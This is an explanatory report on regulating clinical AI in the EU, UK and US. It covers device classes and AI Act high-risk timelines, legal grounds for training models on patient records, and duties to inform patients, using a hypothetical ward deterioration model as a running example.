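| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
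| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
| The same, for vital signs whose variation could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Other medical software | I |

The developer of class I software can usually declare for itself that the product complies. From class IIa upwards, a notified body has to assess the product before sale. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a member state has designated for this task. Rule 11 leaves little medical software in class I, because so much of it informs a diagnosis or a treatment.

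The ward model monitors vital signs and warns of immediate danger, so it probably belongs in class IIb. An assessor could argue for class III, because a patient might die if staff trusted a falsely reassuring score. Both classes involve a notified body, but the class affects how much evidence the developer must supply.

### From medical device to high-risk AI system

The European Commission's overview of the AI Act describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Next come high-risk systems, then systems with limited transparency duties, then everything else. The high-risk level matters most in health care. Its requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

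An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Those laws include the device regulation and a similar regulation for laboratory tests. AI software in class IIa or above is therefore normally high-risk, while class I software is not high-risk under this article. The ward model is itself the medical device, so its developer does not need to decide whether it is a "safety component".

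The question of whether AI is a safety component arises when it is part of a larger machine, such as an infusion pump or a scanner. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the definition. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that suggests the order of a scanner's appointments would probably not be a safety component, but one that limits the radiation dose would be.

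The second way is through a list of uses in Annex III, which applies whether or not the system is part of a regulated product. Several of these stand-alone uses concern health:

- systems that triage emergency patients, sort emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances
- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care
- systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance
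- systems that recognise emotions, where the Act does not prohibit them

A developer can conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The developer must then document that assessment before sale and register the system. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which a program that scores individual patients for urgency would usually do.

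If a triage system on the list is also a medical device, its developer follows the assessment procedure in device law, according to the European Parliament and Council. The ward model's patients are already in hospital beds, so it is not an emergency triage system and only the first route can apply to it.

### The new timetable

The legislators postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus took effect three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and less than a week before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

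| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions applied |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus took effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product law together |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that remove duplicate requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products |
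| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until August 2028, the ward model has to comply with device law but not with the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A developer of a triage system that is also a device would be wise to prepare for the earlier date in December 2027, because triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses whether or not the system is a device.

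If the developer first sells the ward model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, and Group B's duties as a user do not apply to the model either. Both exemptions end if the developer significantly changes the design. A change like the one from eCARTv2 to eCARTv5 would almost certainly count. The rule rewards developers for selling early and then leaving their models unchanged, which is an odd incentive for software whose accuracy can decline as patients and practices change.

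Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are never modified. This deadline could matter a great deal in health care if regulators treat public hospitals as public authorities.

The two bodies of law lead to different results for the same products. The results in the table apply if the product contains AI and was not on sale before the relevant date.

| Product | US device law | EU device law | EU AI Act |
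|---|---|---|---|
| Ward model with an alarm | Device | Class IIb or III | High-risk from August 2028 |
| Long-term cardiovascular risk score based on ordinary clinical data | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | Class IIa or higher | High-risk from August 2028 |
| Program that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Device | Class IIa or higher | High-risk from December 2027 |
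| Fitness wristband with no medical claims | Wellness product | Not a device if it is only for lifestyle use | Not high-risk |

US and EU rules differ most for the cardiovascular score. A US developer can sell it without contacting the FDA, but in the EU it will need a notified body's review and, from 2028, will also have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### Should device law come first?

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of both device regulations that would relax the classification of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, 2026). The most important change for AI would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Product laws in Section A apply alongside the Act's high-risk requirements, while those in Section B largely replace them, so the move would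 make device law the main framework for medical AI.

The argument for the move is that the two laws duplicate each other's requirements. Both require the developer to manage risks, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and monitor the product after sale. A small company could spend a lot of time describing the same alarm in two sets of terms, and notified bodies would have to check both, though repeating the work would not benefit patients.

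The TÜV association, which represents German testing and certification companies, argues that the move would sacrifice safeguards. It has an interest in the outcome, because some of its members are notified bodies and could earn more from assessments under two laws. Its objection still has merit, because device law requires products to be safe and perform as claimed but has no detailed equivalent of the AI Act's rules on bias in training data. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. They also note that developers can already combine the two laws' risk and quality procedures.

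The Commission's proposal would also affect health providers. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out what users of high-risk systems must do, such as assigning competent people to oversee them. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Article 26 is not among them, so Group B would lose most of its duties under the Act. Duplication is a much weaker argument for removing those duties, because device law is mainly about developers.

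The Omnibus already offers a narrower solution. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited where product law gives equal or better protection. This power covers requirements for developers and other suppliers, but not Article 26, and it must not reduce the overall level of protection. This solution seems the better way to deal with duplication, provided the Commission meets the deadline. If the Commission is late, developers will have little time before August 2028 to find out which rules apply to them.

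The legislators did choose Section B for machinery, but they also ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028, to avoid a gap between the two. A similar obligation for medical devices would answer much of the TÜV association's objection, though the machinery version does not cover users' duties.

The reform is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have to agree on the same text. Medical devices remain in Section A in the meantime,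 so developers have to prepare for high-risk duties that may largely disappear before they apply.

The planned changes to device classes could have a similar effect even if devices stay in Section A. Any software that moved down to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1).

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so classification there depends on device law alone. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU directives and contain nothing like Rule 11, so some decision support software that needs a notified body in the EU is class I in Great Britain, and its developer can declare compliance itself. The ward model may still need an outside assessment because it monitors vital signs. Great Britain also accepts devices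 with the EU's CE mark, so a developer that has completed the European procedure does not have to repeat it.

The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework for medical AI. The commission brings together clinicians, technology companies, regulators and patient representatives, and it took public evidence over the following winter. Its recommendations, due in 2026, will not change any product's class unless the government amends the 2002 regulations.

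## What permission is needed before patients' data train an AI system?

Whether a developer may train a product such as the ward model on patients' records depends on data protection law, health privacy law and research ethics, not on the product's class under device law. These rules rarely require anyone to ask each patient for permission, and the eCARTv5 team did not have to.

### Six forms of permission

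Group A could share its records under any of six arrangements, some of which it could combine:

- Specific consent: each patient agrees to one described project, such as training the ward model.
- Broad consent: each patient agrees to future uses within stated limits, such as research on acute illness, without hearing about each project.
- Dynamic consent: patients see new projects on a website or app and can change their choices over time.
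- Opt-out: Group A may use the records unless a patient objects.
- Waiver: an ethics committee lets the project go ahead without consent, usually because the risk is low and asking everyone is impracticable.
- De-identification: Group A removes or changes details until the data no longer readily point to a person, and many of the rules then stop applying.

Dynamic consent appeals most when data are collected continuously, as from a wristband. In *Toward equitable digital health*, Bangla, Kapoor and Jeer (2026) argue that consent designed for a single study or clinical visit is increasingly inadequate for continuous collection and changing uses. Their paper is a narrative review of 22 sources, so this is more informed opinion than measurement. Dynamic consent also depends on people logging in, and the default setting applies to those who never return.

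### The Declaration of Taipei and CIOMS

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Taipei* (2016) is stricter than most laws, but it applies only to identifiable data. Data collected for one research project require specific consent. A database for many uses can rely on something close to broad consent, but only if patients know its purpose, who can have access, whether anyone will use it commercially, and that they cannot withdraw data that are no longer identifiable. An independent ethics committee must approve both the database and the use of its data.

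The declaration allows a waiver only for a "clearly identified, serious and immediate threat" to the population's health, which could include an epidemic but not a hospital alarm. Group A would have to rely on another clause, which allows different procedures if a democratically adopted national law authorises them and strict data protection rules apply. Doctors in a country with opt-out registries could not follow the declaration without that clause.

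The CIOMS guidelines give ethics committees more discretion. For data from routine care, they call for an informed opt-out, in which patients know about the arrangement and have a real chance to object. A committee may also waive consent if the research would not be feasible without a waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. The ward model could plausibly meet all three conditions.

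The World Medical Association is revising its declaration, partly because of AI. The association's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) describes a third expert meeting, held in June 2026, that dealt mainly with equity, including the fair sharing of research benefits.

### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. A developer needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent or scientific research. The lawful basis can be consent, a public task or "legitimate interest", which requires the organisation to weigh its reasons against the interests of the people concerned. A developer relying on legitimate interest still needs an Article 9 exception to use health data.

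The research exception needs a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes and stores the key separately. The permission needed for the ward model can therefore differ between countries. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets a hospital reuse its own treatment records for research and quality assurance without consent, but generally forbids it to pass personal data to third parties on that basis. If Group A were in Germany, it could train the model itself more easily than it could send the records to the developer.

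It is also unclear how much commercial AI development counts as scientific research. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves, favour a broad reading that includes privately funded research, and they accept consent to whole areas of research. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single definition of scientific research. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, an announcement by the board of EU data protection authorities, supported this. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the authorities also supported a limited exemption from the duty to inform people about research on their data. But EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that an early draft from the member states had removed the definition.

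The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, commercial research can count as scientific. But doctors owe patients a separate duty of confidentiality. In England, a project that uses identifiable records without patients' consent usually needs special approval, given on the advice of an independent group.

### Pending changes to the GDPR

The Commission also proposed a clause confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data. The member states' draft still rejected it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) includes such a clause, despite opposition from Germany, Austria and Estonia.

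This clause would be of little help to the ward model's developer. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the accompanying exception for health and other sensitive data covers only data that end up in a training set incidentally. A developer that finds such data has to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The ward model's developer wants Group A's records because they consist of health data, so it would still need consent, the research exception or another ground in Article 9. The EDPB considers the legitimate interest clause unnecessary because the law already allows some developers to rely on that basis.

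A less well-known clause in the Council's text could matter more to hospitals. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the definition of personal data. But the clause adds that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party who cannot identify the people behind them. The EU's Court of Justice decided something similar in September 2025. If Group A kept the key and the developer had no other means of identifying patients, much of the GDPR might not apply to the developer, though Group A would still need a legal ground for sharing the records. The main dispute would then be whether detailed hospital data can identify a patient without the key.

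None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is a 2025 regulation that creates a common procedure for secondary use. Its text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, expressly permits the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" as part of health research that aims to benefit patients, professionals or health administrators. Companies can apply as well as universities. For the ward model, the procedure would work like this:

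1. The developer applies to a health data access body, a public authority in its member state or in Group A's. It describes the data, the purpose, the expected benefit and the safeguards.
2. The access body checks the application and decides within three months, or six if it extends the deadline. It has to provide anonymised data unless the developer shows that these will not do.
3. If it grants a data permit, the access body obtains the records from Group A. Group A has no general right to refuse.
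4. The developer trains the model in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that lets people analyse records but not take them away. Only non-personal data may leave.

Patients do not consent at any stage. Instead, the law forbids permit holders from using the data for advertising, for decisions about job offers, or to exclude people from insurance or raise their premiums. It also forbids them from trying to re-identify anyone.

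Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but the opt-out is limited. It does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, and a permit can last ten years and be extended once for up to ten more. Hospitals do not have to keep identifying details just to honour objections. A member state may also let public bodies, and those working for them, use the data of people who have opted out, for example for research of important public interest. The right to opt out covers only secondary use "under this Regulation". If Group A shared records with the developer through an ordinary contract, patients would have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

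EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists start dates from 2027 to 2035. Member states must name their access bodies by 26 March 2027, and most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. The rules extend to genomic data, clinical trial data and several other categories in 2031. A developer that wants to train the ward model this winter therefore cannot use the new procedure.

### HIPAA and the US research rule

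HIPAA binds health plans, most health providers and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital that wants to use identifiable records for research needs each patient's written authorisation, or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. But it may use records for its own "health care operations", such as improving quality, without either. This makes it easier for a hospital to build a model for its own wards than to supply the same records to a company. HIPAA also restricts the sale of identifiable records.

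A hospital avoids these limits if it de-identifies the records, which it can do in two ways:

- Safe Harbor: it removes 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers, most location details and every part of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.
- Expert determination: a person with suitable statistical expertise concludes, and documents, that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA sets no numerical limit.

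The ward model needs data on how a patient's breathing changed overnight, but not the date. Group A could therefore replace dates with hours since admission and still use Safe Harbor. Nurses' notes are harder to de-identify, because names can appear anywhere in free text. Expert determination would probably let the developer keep more detail.

The Common Rule, which governs research on people that US federal agencies conduct or fund, also leaves out data that researchers cannot readily link to a person. For identifiable data, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable otherwise. The rule has offered broad consent as an alternative since its last revision, but if a patient refuses it, a board cannot later waive consent for that patient's data. This gives hospitals a reason not to ask for broad consent, because a board can still waive consent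 for patients who were never asked.

In January 2025, the US health department proposed changes to HIPAA's security rule. These would affect how organisations protect electronic records, including those they use with AI, but would not change the grounds for using records to train it.

| Framework | What could permit training on Group A's records | What a patient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Taipei | Consent or a procedure under national law, with ethical review | Withdraw identifiable data from future use |
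| CIOMS | Informed opt-out or a committee's waiver | Object, unless a committee has waived consent |
| GDPR | A lawful basis plus explicit consent or a research exception | Withdraw consent, or object in some cases |
| European Health Data Space | A data permit | Opt out before the permit is issued |
| HIPAA, identifiable records | Authorisation or a waiver | Refuse authorisation, but not a waiver |
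| HIPAA, de-identified records | Safe Harbor or expert determination | Nothing |

### Two transfers to Google

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that warned clinicians of acute kidney injury. Streams used a fixed NHS formula and no machine learning, so the dispute was more about digital health than AI. The trust relied on implied consent, which covers sharing for a patient's own care. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, because patients would not reasonably have expected a test on this scale. The regulator required the trust to change its practice but did not fine it.

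A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone in the data set. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024. Prismall had to rely on facts common to all 1.6 million people, and those facts did not show that each person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information.

In *Dinerstein v. Google*, the University of Chicago's hospital had sent Google the records of adult patients from 2009 to 2016 so that Google could use machine learning to develop predictive models. The records had no names, but they kept dates of service and free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, a patient, argued that Google could use its other data to work out who the patients were. In July 2023 a federal appeals court held that Dinerstein could not sue, because the complaint did not plausibly allege that Google had identified anyone or was about to. Google's contract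 with the hospital prohibited it from trying to identify patients. The court did not have to decide whether the hospital had de-identified the records properly.

Neither court approved the transfer in question. After these cases, patients who can't show what happened to their own data have little chance of a remedy in court, which leaves regulators to enforce the rules. A regulator did investigate the Royal Free.

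### How well does de-identification work?

The measured risk of re-identification varies far more than some experts suggest when they say "there is no such thing as anonymous data", a view that Ienca and colleagues quote.

Estimates of re-identification risk vary widely. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any data set. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a US state's population could be uniquely identified from data that meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard. The range was 10% to 60% for HIPAA's "limited data sets", which keep dates and postcodes and require a data use agreement.

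These results are compatible. A person's record can be unique in a data set without revealing their name, and an attacker who wants to use 15 attributes to identify someone must already know those attributes. Local news stories sometimes contain enough information to identify a patient. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, bought hospital discharge data from Washington State for $50, compared them with 81 news stories about people in hospital, and matched 35 of the stories to a record. The data had not gone through Safe Harbor, but they were legally on sale.

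In the ward model's data, each patient's sequence of vital signs is probably unique, but few outsiders would have a second copy to compare it with. Admission dates and unusual diagnoses are the bigger risk. This is a reason to control access as well as remove details, as the European Health Data Space does. US law does not require committee review for research on anonymised data, but Ienca and colleagues also cite a review of ethical and legal documents, most of which described committee review as necessary even for that research.

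### What a trained model keeps

Older consent rules are based on the assumption that the data stay in a database. But a model trained on the data can be shared elsewhere, and it may contain some of the records. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated text with GPT-2, an early language model, and picked 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 were verbatim from its training data, and some of these contained names and contact details.

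The risk can be greater with medical images. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), Dar and colleagues trained image generators on several sets of scans. On average, the models memorised about 37% of the training images, and about 69% of the synthetic images were copies of real patients' scans. By contrast, in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues tried simple methods on a smaller language model and could not recover meaningful links between patients' names and their conditions, though they warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. The risk depends heavily on the type of model, the amount of repetition in the data and the attacker's access. The ward model outputs only a single score, so an attacker could recover much less of patients' records from it than from a model that generates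 text or scans.

In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data is insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR applies to the model itself. The question of whether a model is anonymous will also arise in the European Health Data Space when a developer wants to take a finished model out of the secure environment.

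Memorisation also complicates withdrawal. The World Medical Association applies the right to withdraw only to future use of the data, and under the GDPR withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a Group A patient withdrew after training, the developer could delete the record from its files, but the patient's data would still influence the model unless the developer retrained it. Methods for removing one person's influence exist but are hard to verify in large models. Regulators can also require a company to destroy a model. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built with data that its weight loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Regulators are unlikely to require this for a working hospital alarm when a single patient withdraws consent.

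A model can also infer things that patients never disclosed. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models that identified patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists do not see race in the scans. A patient who agreed to share an X-ray for lung research has not knowingly agreed to reveal their race. No consent form could list everything that a future model might infer from the data collected.

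### Apps and chatbots

Whether HIPAA covers health information depends on who holds it. A hospital's discharge letter is covered while the hospital holds it. If the patient pastes the letter into an ordinary consumer chatbot, HIPAA does not cover that copy, and whether it can become training data depends largely on the company's terms. The same is true of data from most fitness trackers, period trackers and genetic tests that people buy for themselves.

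Other US laws fill part of this gap. The FTC can act against deceptive promises and unauthorised disclosures. In 2023 it obtained a $1.5 million penalty from GoodRx, a drug discount service that had shared users' health information with advertising companies. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which is stronger than the law in most states, requires a company to get consent before it collects or shares consumer health data beyond what it needs to provide its service.

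When the genetic testing company 23andMe failed, the protection of its customers' data depended heavily on who won the auction for the business. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the data of about 15 million customers, and by that June some 1.9 million of them had asked it to delete their data. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business and promised to keep its privacy policies.

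In the EU, the GDPR applies to app and chatbot companies as well as to hospitals, and health data keep their special status whoever holds them. The European Health Data Space will also require all but the smallest companies that hold data from wellness apps to make them available for approved secondary uses, although member states may add stricter safeguards. From 2029, companies other than the app's owner may be able to apply for a permit to train a model on a European user's sleep records, subject to the user's right to opt out.

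### Consent or oversight?

Ienca and colleagues observe that informed consent is often impractical for studies of millions of past records. Consent poses a further problem for models like the ward model, because the sickest patients are the hardest to ask. Tu and colleagues (2004), in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network*, reported that nurses obtained consent from 39% of eligible patients in one phase of the registry and 51% in the next. Of the patients who enrolled, 7% died in hospital, compared with 22% of those who did not enroll. A deterioration model trained only on consenting patients would have missed many of the cases it was supposed to learn from.

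The default also strongly affects how many patients' data can be used. In a systematic review of consent for the reuse of routine health data, De Man and colleagues (2023) found one study that directly compared the two methods: 21% of patients opted in when they had to, while 95.6% stayed in when they had to opt out. Supporters of oversight can cite these figures to argue that few people object strongly, and supporters of individual control can reply that silence is poor evidence of agreement.

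Campaigners for individual control direct much of their anger at companies. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the privacy group Max Schrems founded, calls the Council's position on AI training "digital expropriation". In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems warned that whatever people have entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. His warning goes too far for hospital records, because the Council's exception excludes the deliberate collection of health data. But people do distrust technology companies with their health data. In a 2018 survey by the investment firm Rock Health, 72% of US respondents were willing to share it with their doctor and 11% with a technology company.

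People also act on this distrust when they hear about a plan late. In 2021 the NHS announced that it would collect patients' records from family doctors across England for planning and research. More than a million people opted out of data sharing in one month, and the NHS postponed the plan. Still, only about one person in twenty in England has registered a national opt-out. This suggests that most people will tolerate secondary use, but a badly explained project can quickly lead many people to opt out.

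Oversight can also fail. In 2025 NHS England paused work on Foresight, an AI model that researchers were training on de-identified records of 57 million people. Representatives of family doctors complained that the doctors had supplied their patients' data for research on COVID-19 and had not known about the model. The national opt-out does not normally cover data de-identified in this way, so the training set could include records of patients who had objected to secondary use.

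Teodorowski describes a position between the two camps, called a social licence, under which researchers must do more than the law requires. They need to listen to the public as well as inform it, give people some power over how projects run, and produce benefits that the public recognises. There is little evidence that this works. Of the 53 papers in Teodorowski's review, 28 were discussion papers and only three were evaluations.

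For the ward model, the case for requiring individual consent is weak, because the requirement would make the model worse for the patients who need it most. The case for an opt-out that patients know about is much stronger, and the developer would lose few records. The opt-out should also cover de-identified data, since most patients who object to a company using their records are unlikely to care whether the records legally count as de-identified. An independent committee should still examine the purpose and the buyer, because patients who don't opt out have not examined either.

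## Must patients be told, or asked, when AI is used in their care?

Once Group B installs the ward model, it may have any of three duties to its patients: telling them that AI is involved, asking their permission, and offering them a human alternative or an explanation. Guidelines often don't separate these duties, but a hospital can fulfil one without the others. It can tell patients about the software with a poster in the waiting room and still give them no way to refuse it, and a patient who agrees to the software may never learn why it flagged them.

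### Telling patients about AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that this covers health care chatbots. Users must learn this no later than their first interaction, and mentioning it in the terms and conditions or calling the software an "assistant" is not enough. For health advice, the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be necessary.

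Most AI that clinicians use falls outside this duty. The developer does not have to build in a notice if the system is only for trained health professionals, because they will obviously know what they are using. Patients also need not be told that AI drafted a message if a member of staff properly reviewed and sent it. The ward model shows its score to nurses and never converses with patients, so Article 50 does not help patients at Group B.

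*California AB 3030* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, rather than developers, to include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human when they use generative AI to send patients clinical information. The disclaimer must appear at the top of an email, at the start and end of an audio message, and on screen throughout a chat, according to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024). Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024) notes that the law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

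AB 3030 also exempts any message that a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed. A post on LexBlog warns that review could become a rubber stamp and give patients a false sense of security. A small study provides some evidence for this. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. Under AB 3030, all those replies could have been sent without a disclaimer.

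Texas has two disclosure laws. The first, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's record. The second, in effect since January 2026, is broader and covers AI used "in relation to" a health care service or treatment, which could include the ward model. Patients must receive the disclosure by the date of the first service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. But the second law requires telling patients that they are interacting with an AI system, which Group B's patients are not really doing, so it is uncertain whether the law applies to them. Neither law has an exemption like California's for messages that a clinician has reviewed.

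*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the voluntary guidance issued by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, is vaguer. It recommends that hospitals notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant", but does not specify when either applies. It also recommends educating patients about the "use and benefit" of AI tools, without mentioning risks in the same sentence, and gives consumer confidence and adoption of the tools as reasons. A hospital could follow this advice with a leaflet that only promotes the tools.

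### Decisions, explanations and human review

The AI Act's *Article 26*, reproduced online by the European Commission, separately requires health providers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. This duty applies only to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage and eligibility for public health care. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation.

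The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation. If a health provider bases a decision on a listed system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

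The ward model is not on the Annex III list. Even after the high-risk rules apply to devices in 2028, Group B will therefore have no duty under Article 26 to tell patients about it, and patients will have no right to an explanation under Article 86. A patient triaged by software in the emergency department will have both rights, but will lose them on moving to a ward where different software decides whether an alarm sounds. This difference does not seem to serve patients' interests. The duty to inform has no exception for emergencies, although triage is the most obvious clinical use on the list.

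The GDPR gives stronger rights, but in fewer cases. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision uses health data, it needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Even after consenting, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that this means an intelligible account of how the system used their data, not just a formula.

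Group B can say that its nurses make the decisions, which is a good answer if the nurses examine the patient and sometimes overrule the score, but a weaker one if they always follow it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court has not applied this reasoning to hospital alarms. The most difficult case would be a patient for whom no alarm sounds, because nobody might look at the score. The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025 but kept tighter limits for decisions based on health data.

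### Asking permission

None of these US laws requires permission to use AI in care, and in the EU only the GDPR does, for a narrow group of decisions. WHO's 2021 guidance goes further, saying that informed consent should cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment plans, and that nobody should lose essential services for refusing. India's 2023 ICMR guidelines likewise say patients should be free to choose or reject AI technologies. Under either document, Group B would have to discuss the ward model with patients and have a plan for those who refuse.

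| Source | Who must act | Tell the patient? | Ask permission? | Human or explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Developer | Yes, if patients interact with the system directly | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Health provider | Yes, for listed uses such as emergency triage | No | Explanation of some harmful decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation that controls the data | Yes | Explicit consent, unless a law permits the decision | Human review and an explanation |
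| California AB 3030 | Health provider | Yes, unless a clinician has reviewed the message | No | Instructions for reaching a human |
| Texas laws | Practitioner or health provider | Yes | No | No |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Health provider | "When appropriate" | "Where and when relevant" | Not specified |
| WHO, 2021 | Governments, developers and health providers | Yes | Yes | Refusal must not cost the patient essential care |

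### An example: AI that takes notes

Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool, often called an ambient scribe, that records the consultation and drafts the note. The doctor corrects the draft and saves it in the patient's record. The tool makes no decision about treatment, but it records everything the patient says, including things the doctor would not have written down.

In California, a doctor must ask the patient before using an AI tool that records their conversation, but this duty comes from the law on recording, not from a law on AI. *Penal Code section 632* makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, up to a year in jail, or both. AB 3030 adds little, since it covers messages to patients and exempts those that a clinician has reviewed.

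Patients have begun to sue over the use of AI in their care. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare after learning from the notes of a July 2025 appointment that a San Diego clinic had recorded it with software from the company Abridge, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients (KPBS, 2025). It also alleges that the AI-drafted notes falsely stated that patients had been informed and had agreed (Holland & Knight, 2026). If so, the software produced false evidence of consent, and the doctors who reviewed the notes did not remove it.

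California law lets people claim $5,000 per unlawful recording, so a class of 100,000 could in theory seek $500 million. Saucedo's lawyers also argue that Sharp needed written authorisation to share medical information with an outside company. This claim looks weaker because the state's medical confidentiality law has an exception for companies that process data for health providers. TechTarget reports that patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026. These are allegations. A health provider that can show it asked each patient would have a good defence.

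In Germany, too, the doctor needs the patient's agreement to record, because the criminal code prohibits recording someone's private speech without authorisation. The GDPR does not necessarily require explicit consent to process the data, because it has a separate exception for providing health care. But the practice must tell patients what it does with their data and who receives them.

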